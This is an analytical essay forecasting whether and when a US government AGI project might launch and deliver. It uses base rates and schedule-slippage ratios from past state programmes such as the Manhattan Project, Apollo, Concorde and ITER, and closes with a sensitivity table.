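| *AI 2027*: Washington shares control of a company's main decisions | 2027 | Not yet due |
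| Metaculus median for a launch | February 2028 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner's project | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| 200-researcher market | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| IAPS workshop | End of 2035 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon claim came true more than a year ahead of the scenario. In the summer of 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The contracts were for developing military uses of AI, a smaller step than the partnership the scenario describes for 2027.

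If nothing changes before the end of the year, the $10 billion market's April price of 8% will have been more accurate than its price of 34% the previous July. That is weak evidence about the traders' judgement, since much of the market's time had passed by April. The most important forecasts, Aschenbrenner's and the workshop's, cannot be scored yet because their dates have not passed.

### Recent AI forecasts have erred on the slow side

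Forecasts about AI itself have a longer record, and recently the technology has arrived sooner than most people expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

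Some of the forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

Todd's finding may not apply directly to the workshop, where the forecasters gave a lower probability than the policy experts. Todd measured predictions of what AI could do and how much money it would earn, and nobody has shown that superforecasters are also too slow to expect decisions by a president or Congress. Eighteen months is also a short period, in which one surprise, such as faster progress in reasoning, can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction.

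Faster progress would produce Aschenbrenner's frightening demonstrations sooner and so might bring forward the decision to start a government project. It would also leave less time between that decision and a company reaching AIR-10. Suppose officials need two years to organise a project after they become alarmed. If the alarm comes in 2027 and a company reaches AIR-10 in 2031, they have two years to spare. If both happen a year and a half earlier, they still have two years to spare. But if the alarm comes only six months earlier and a company reaches AIR-10 three years earlier, in 2028, the project starts too late to reach AIR-10 first.

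## What the cases share, where they differ, and an estimate for an AGI project

To estimate when a government AGI project might deliver, a forecaster needs to know how likely a government is to launch one and how long it would then take. Past programmes give much better evidence about how long a project would take than about whether a government would launch one. The table lists an early official schedule for each of sixteen programmes, including two British ones (the supersonic airliner Concorde and the Dungeness B nuclear power station), along with five outside estimates and two launch forecasts. A deadline given only as a year counts as the end of that year.

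| Programme or event | Forecast made | Predicted date | What happened | Slippage ratio | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb (MAUD Committee) | July 1941 | End of 1943 | July 1945 | 1.6 | Sponsor's schedule |
| Apollo landing | May 1961 | 1969 | July 1969 | 0.95 | Sponsor's schedule |
| Concorde in service | November 1962 | 1970 | January 1976 | 1.6 | Sponsor's schedule |
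| Dungeness B | 1965 | 1970 | 1983 | 3.2 | Sponsor's schedule |
| Fifth Generation hardware | 1982 | 1992 | 1993 | 1.1 | Sponsor's schedule |
| DARPA's autonomous land vehicle | October 1983 | 1993 | DARPA cancelled it in 1988 | None | Sponsor's schedule |
| Space Exploration Initiative | 1989 | 2001 | Congress refused the money | None | Sponsor's schedule |
| Human genome sequence | April 1990 | 2005 | April 2003 | 0.8 | Sponsor's schedule |
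| Vision for Space Exploration | January 2004 | 2020 | Government cancelled it in 2010 | None | Sponsor's schedule |
| ITER | 2006 | 2016 | Operation proposed for 2034 | 2.8 | Sponsor's schedule |
| Chinese space station | 2010 | Around 2020 | Late 2022 | 1.2 | Sponsor's schedule |
| Chinese electric-car sales | 2015 | 2025 | 2021 | 0.6 | Sponsor's schedule |
| C919 airliner | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 1.5 | Sponsor's schedule |
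| China makes half its own chips | 2015 | 2020 | About 2033 on present trends | 3.4 | Sponsor's schedule |
| Artemis landing | March 2019 | 2024 | Now due by the end of 2028 | 1.7 | Sponsor's schedule |
| Warp Speed's 300 million doses | June 2020 | January 2021 | Late April 2021 | 1.4 | Sponsor's schedule |
| First Soviet bomb | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | August 1949 | 0.2 | Outside estimate |
| First Chinese bomb | December 1960 | 1963, taken as mid-year | October 1964 | 1.5 | Outside estimate |
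| Crewed Mars landing | 1964 | 2000 | Nobody has attempted it | None | Outside estimate |
| Iranian bomb | January 1995 | About 2000 | None by June 2025 | At least 6 | Outside estimate |
| Covid vaccine for the public | June 2020 | September or October 2021 | April 2021 | 0.6 | Outside estimate |
| Aschenbrenner's AGI project | June 2024 | End of 2028 | Not yet due | None | Launch forecast |
| China merges its AI research (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it | None | Launch forecast |

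The median ratio for the sponsors' sixteen schedules is 1.6, counting the three programmes that governments dropped as later than all the others. It is still 1.6 without the Chinese targets for electric cars, airliners and chips. Only three of the sixteen programmes met their dates. The ratios for ITER, Artemis and Chinese chips are projections and could rise. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026) reports that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged a range of challenges to the 2028 landing in October.

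Outside estimates missed in both directions, so the 1.6 ratio does not apply to them. For China's bomb, a wide range worked better than a single date. In April 1962, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) forecast that the first test would probably come after 1963, perhaps by several years. The test came less than ten months into 1964. The two launch forecasts have no ratios, and even with them, two cases would be too few to correct Aschenbrenner's date.

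### Britain's airliner and reactors

These sixteen programmes are not a random sample, and people who propose new ones usually cite the successes. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), an Oxford study, argues that the post-war United States was the exception and that Britain's experience is a useful warning. It examines Britain's two most ambitious state-led technology programmes of the period, Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR). In 1977 the economist David Henderson called them "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". He estimated their combined loss at the equivalent of £33 billion in 2023 prices.

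In November 1962 the Ministry of Aviation expected Concorde to enter service in 1970 "or thereabouts", according to The Spectator (1964). The first flight was due in 1966 but took place in 1969, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1962 supersonic civil air travel*. Commercial service began on 21 January 1976, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The History of Government blog's *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019) describes this as three years behind schedule, which implies a later target date of about 1973. In the mid-1960s planners assumed that factories would build 150 aircraft, but officials later advised limiting production to 14 for commercial use.

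The reactor programme was even later. In 1965 the government chose the AGR over American designs, largely because of an assessment of the bids for Dungeness B. The Atomic Energy Authority, which had designed the AGR, helped assess the bids. Dungeness B was due in 1970 but was not finished until 1983, and it cost more than twice the estimate after inflation. Yet the Authority had finished Calder Hall, its first full-scale nuclear plant, on time and within budget in 1956, so an organisation's past punctuality can be a poor guide to its next project.

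Some officials had private doubts about these programmes. In 1962 the Treasury thought Concorde's costs were certain to rise. In 1965 staff at the Ministry of Power feared that the design of the AGR's pressure vessel was unfinished, but their concern did not reach the Treasury, which had suspicions of its own. In 1970 officials gave the technology minister a strong case for cancelling Concorde, but he left much of it out of a paper for the Cabinet. A forecaster would have done well to listen to officials who knew the plans but didn't run the programmes, though their advice became public only much later.

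Kelsey thinks the choice of rival mattered more than how the programmes were organised. The United States was racing the Soviet Union, while Britain was trying to beat the United States, which accounted for 69% of the world's research and development spending in 1960. Britain's choice of rival is a better explanation for its failure to export any AGRs than for the 18 years Dungeness B took. Still, a medium-sized country starting its own AGI project would be in a position more like Britain's than Apollo-era America's.

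### Features of the punctual programmes

A known technical principle seems close to essential for meeting a forecast date. The genome project and China's electric-car industry had one, and the AI programmes of the 1980s did not. But a known principle is not enough, because engineers still have to design and build the full-size machine. NASA had landed on the Moon six times before it began missing its Artemis dates, and British engineers had run a small advanced gas-cooled reactor before they set the date they missed for Dungeness B.

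The effect of money is less consistent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the bomb project and Apollo with American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. Energy research averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars from 1975 to 1980, the same as Apollo, but people generally consider it less successful. Funding rose and fell quickly in all three cases, so the two successes did not depend on steady money, though they had enough while they needed it. The bomb project's first budget was about $148 million for 1942–44, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, and congressional leaders gave it almost unlimited funds while knowing almost nothing about it. The genome project and China's chip industry don't fit this pattern, since the first finished early on less than its planned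 annual budget and the second missed its target despite enormous investment.

Urgency helped when it produced a single goal. Fear of Germany led to the atomic bomb and fear of the Soviet Union led to a Moon landing, while the energy crisis led to several goals that sometimes conflicted. President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", but that did not settle which technology to build. The Soviet Union was also racing to the Moon but never landed anyone there, and the genome project finished early despite having no serious rival for its first eight years.

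Pursuing several methods at once protected the bomb project and Operation Warp Speed against choosing the wrong one. But Apollo succeeded with one lander, and Artemis is late despite having two. A measurable end point doesn't prevent delay either. Concorde was late even though anyone could see whether it was carrying passengers. Such an end point mainly helps by exposing delay early, as it did for the genome project in 1993.

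Sixteen programmes are too few to separate the effects of five features, and anyone who classifies them now already knows how they turned out. An AGI project would probably have money and urgency, and the leading companies already provide several parallel efforts. It would lack an agreed end point because definitions of AGI differ. The delivery date depends most on whether the technical principle is known.

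### Whether AGI has become an engineering problem

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) proposes judging this by whether a field has reached a "runway", a period when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and a huge engineering effort could finish the job within several years. Before that point, extra money achieves little. In the paper's example, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

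Levin and Maas consider three possibilities. Researchers may still need to make basic discoveries before reaching the runway, or they may have reached it already without most people noticing. There may also be no runway, if one last discovery suddenly makes AGI possible on existing computers. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that the field had not reached the runway. They suggested six signals that would show it had, and the table compares these with the position in December 2026.

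| Signal | What would count | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defined sub-problems | A list of problems whose solutions would add up to AGI | No agreed list |
| Predictable returns | A known relation between resources and results | Partly: researchers can predict some gains from more computing power, but not when a system will reach AGI |
| Dependence on capital | Progress relies more on equipment than on rare discoveries | Largely present |
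| Parallel approaches | Several ways round each obstacle | Partly: many teams, but they use similar methods |
| Fast feedback | Researchers can test ideas quickly | Strong for mathematics and programming, weaker for long practical jobs |
| Behaviour of informed parties | Laboratories or governments suddenly commit far more money | Present for companies, but not for governments |

The behaviour of companies has changed most. In 2020 Levin and Maas noted that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and took this as evidence that AGI was not yet an engineering problem. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026. Investors now behave as if money can buy progress. But AI can be very profitable without becoming AGI, so their spending doesn't prove that AGI can be built without another major discovery.

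The companies' growth also weakens an assumption behind the Manhattan Project comparison. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, which Levin and Maas calculated was equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. They expected private companies to be effectively unable to spend that much. Companies now can, so a government project would add proportionally less to existing work than the Manhattan Project did and would probably save less time.

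A government can also misjudge how close a technology is, as Levin and Maas think DARPA did with Strategic Computing. Launching an AGI project would therefore show that officials believed AGI was close, which is weaker evidence than a working method.

### The chance of a launch by the end of 2030

The narrowest reference class contains the two American programmes that reached 0.4% of GDP. Two launches in about 85 years is a rate of 2.4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one launch in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is 1 − 0.976⁴, or 9%.

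A wider class adds the ballistic missiles of the 1950s, the genome project, Operation Warp Speed and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. That makes six launches in 85 years, or about 7% a year, which gives a 25% chance of at least one launch over four years (1 − 0.93⁴). The additions are debatable. By Levin and Maas's figures, the genome project cost about $400 million a year, a two-hundredth of the cost of a programme of Apollo's relative size. Leaving it out lowers the four-year chance to 22%, and adding the energy programme of the 1970s to the six raises it to 29%.

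The small number of past launches adds more uncertainty. If launches happen at random at a constant rate, the 90% interval for the chance of a launch within four years is 2% to 26% based on two past launches, and 12% to 45% based on six. The rate may also have fallen, because the United States has not started a programme of Apollo's relative size since 1961.

These rates cover programmes for any purpose. The next programme might aim at fusion power or a vaccine, and an AI programme might leave companies in control. If half of such launches would be government AGI projects in the strict sense, the 25% falls to about 13%. The half is a guess, but leaving out such a factor would mean counting every large programme as an AGI project.

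Present evidence should then move the figure up or down. Faster AI progress than most forecasters expected, competition with China, and the government's growing access to unreleased models should all raise it. Officials are also considering the government's role more seriously. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*), so its advice is due around the beginning of February 2027.

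Other evidence should lower the figure. The task force has no budget or statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The safety accord that several AI companies signed with President Trump is one page long and has no penalties or timeline. Companies are also already working on AGI, which would be the project's goal.

The Department of Energy considers Roosevelt's December 1942 approval to build the atomic bomb almost inevitable after the decisions of the previous year. By January 1942 the project's scientific leaders had access to the president and authorised funds, and the Army's engineers had a role in principle. In December 2026 the Super Intelligence Force answers directly to Trump, but there is no public sign of a large budget for an AGI project or of an agency with orders to build one. Evidence of either would justify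 a much higher estimate.

On balance, the evidence seems to favour a launch, and doubling the odds is a reasonable adjustment, though it is a judgement. A 13% chance is odds of about 1 to 7, and doubling them to 2 to 7 gives about 22%. This estimate covers only the United States. Metaculus forecasters are much more confident, with a median launch date in February 2028. To get from 13% to even 50%, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about seven. Looser definitions of a project may explain part of the difference between the estimates.

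### How long the project would take

The launch date matters because lost time is hard to recover. In 1941 the MAUD Committee warned that any considerable delay in expanding the work would postpone the bomb by the same amount.

Suppose an American project begins in January 2028 with a three-year plan, due in January 2031. At the median slippage ratio of 1.6, it would take 4.8 years and deliver in late 2032. At the Chinese space station's ratio of 1.2, it would deliver in August 2031, and at ITER's 2.8, in May 2036. Three of the sixteen programmes never delivered, so the forecast should also include a chance that the project fails.

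The probability estimate uses the full list of ratios. It assumes that any launch comes in the middle of a year from 2027 to 2030, with each year equally likely, and that the plan is always three years long. A project launched in mid-2028, for example, has 4.5 years until the end of 2032, so it would finish by then if its ratio were 1.5 or less. Seven of the sixteen programmes had ratios in that range. Averaged over the four launch years, the chance of finishing is 36% by the end of 2032 and 64% by the end of 2035.

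Multiplying by the 22% chance of a launch gives an 8% chance that the project itself delivers AGI by the end of 2032, and a 14% chance by the end of 2035. Both figures depend on AGI being roughly as achievable as the goals of past programmes. If AGI requires a method nobody has discovered yet, the land vehicle is a closer precedent than Apollo and the chances are much lower.

### Taking over systems that companies have built

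Slippage matters much less if companies build AGI, or nearly build it, before the government steps in. The project would then need to gain control of existing models, computers and staff. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government could monopolise the necessary computing resources, which would in effect ban other companies from training the most advanced models. The government would not have to formally nationalise the companies.

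A takeover planned to last six months would take just under ten if it ran 1.6 times as long. The delay would be less than four months, compared with 1.8 years for the three-year plan. The date of a government-controlled AGI would depend mostly on when companies developed the technology and when officials decided to act. These events are linked, because officials have a stronger reason to intervene when a company is visibly close to AGI.

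A takeover could still go badly. Stopping a company from releasing a model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, is easier than running the company's research. Staff could resign, owners could go to court, and moving the work to secure sites would take time.

A government could also acquire an AGI-level model within months and still take years to put it into service across its departments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes between demonstrating AGI, deploying it and transforming society with it, which may happen at different times.

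### How far each assumption moves the answer

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class for launches | Six programmes | Two programmes | Chance of launch by 2030 falls from 22% to 9% |
| Share of launches that are strict AGI projects | Half | All | Chance of launch rises to 40% |
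| Effect of present evidence | Doubles the odds | Halves the odds | Chance of launch falls to 7% |
| Start date | January 2028 | January 2029 | Delivery moves from late 2032 to late 2033 |
| Planned length | Three years | Five years | Delivery moves to January 2036 |
| Slippage ratio | 1.6 | 1.0 | Delivery moves to January 2031 |
| Slippage ratio | 1.6 | 2.8 | Delivery moves to May 2036 |
| Source of the technology | Government builds it | Government takes over a finished system | Slippage adds months instead of years |

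Changing one assumption at a time produces estimates from 7% to 40% for the chance of a launch. A count of the large programmes that governments seriously considered and then rejected might narrow that range, but better data on late projects would not.
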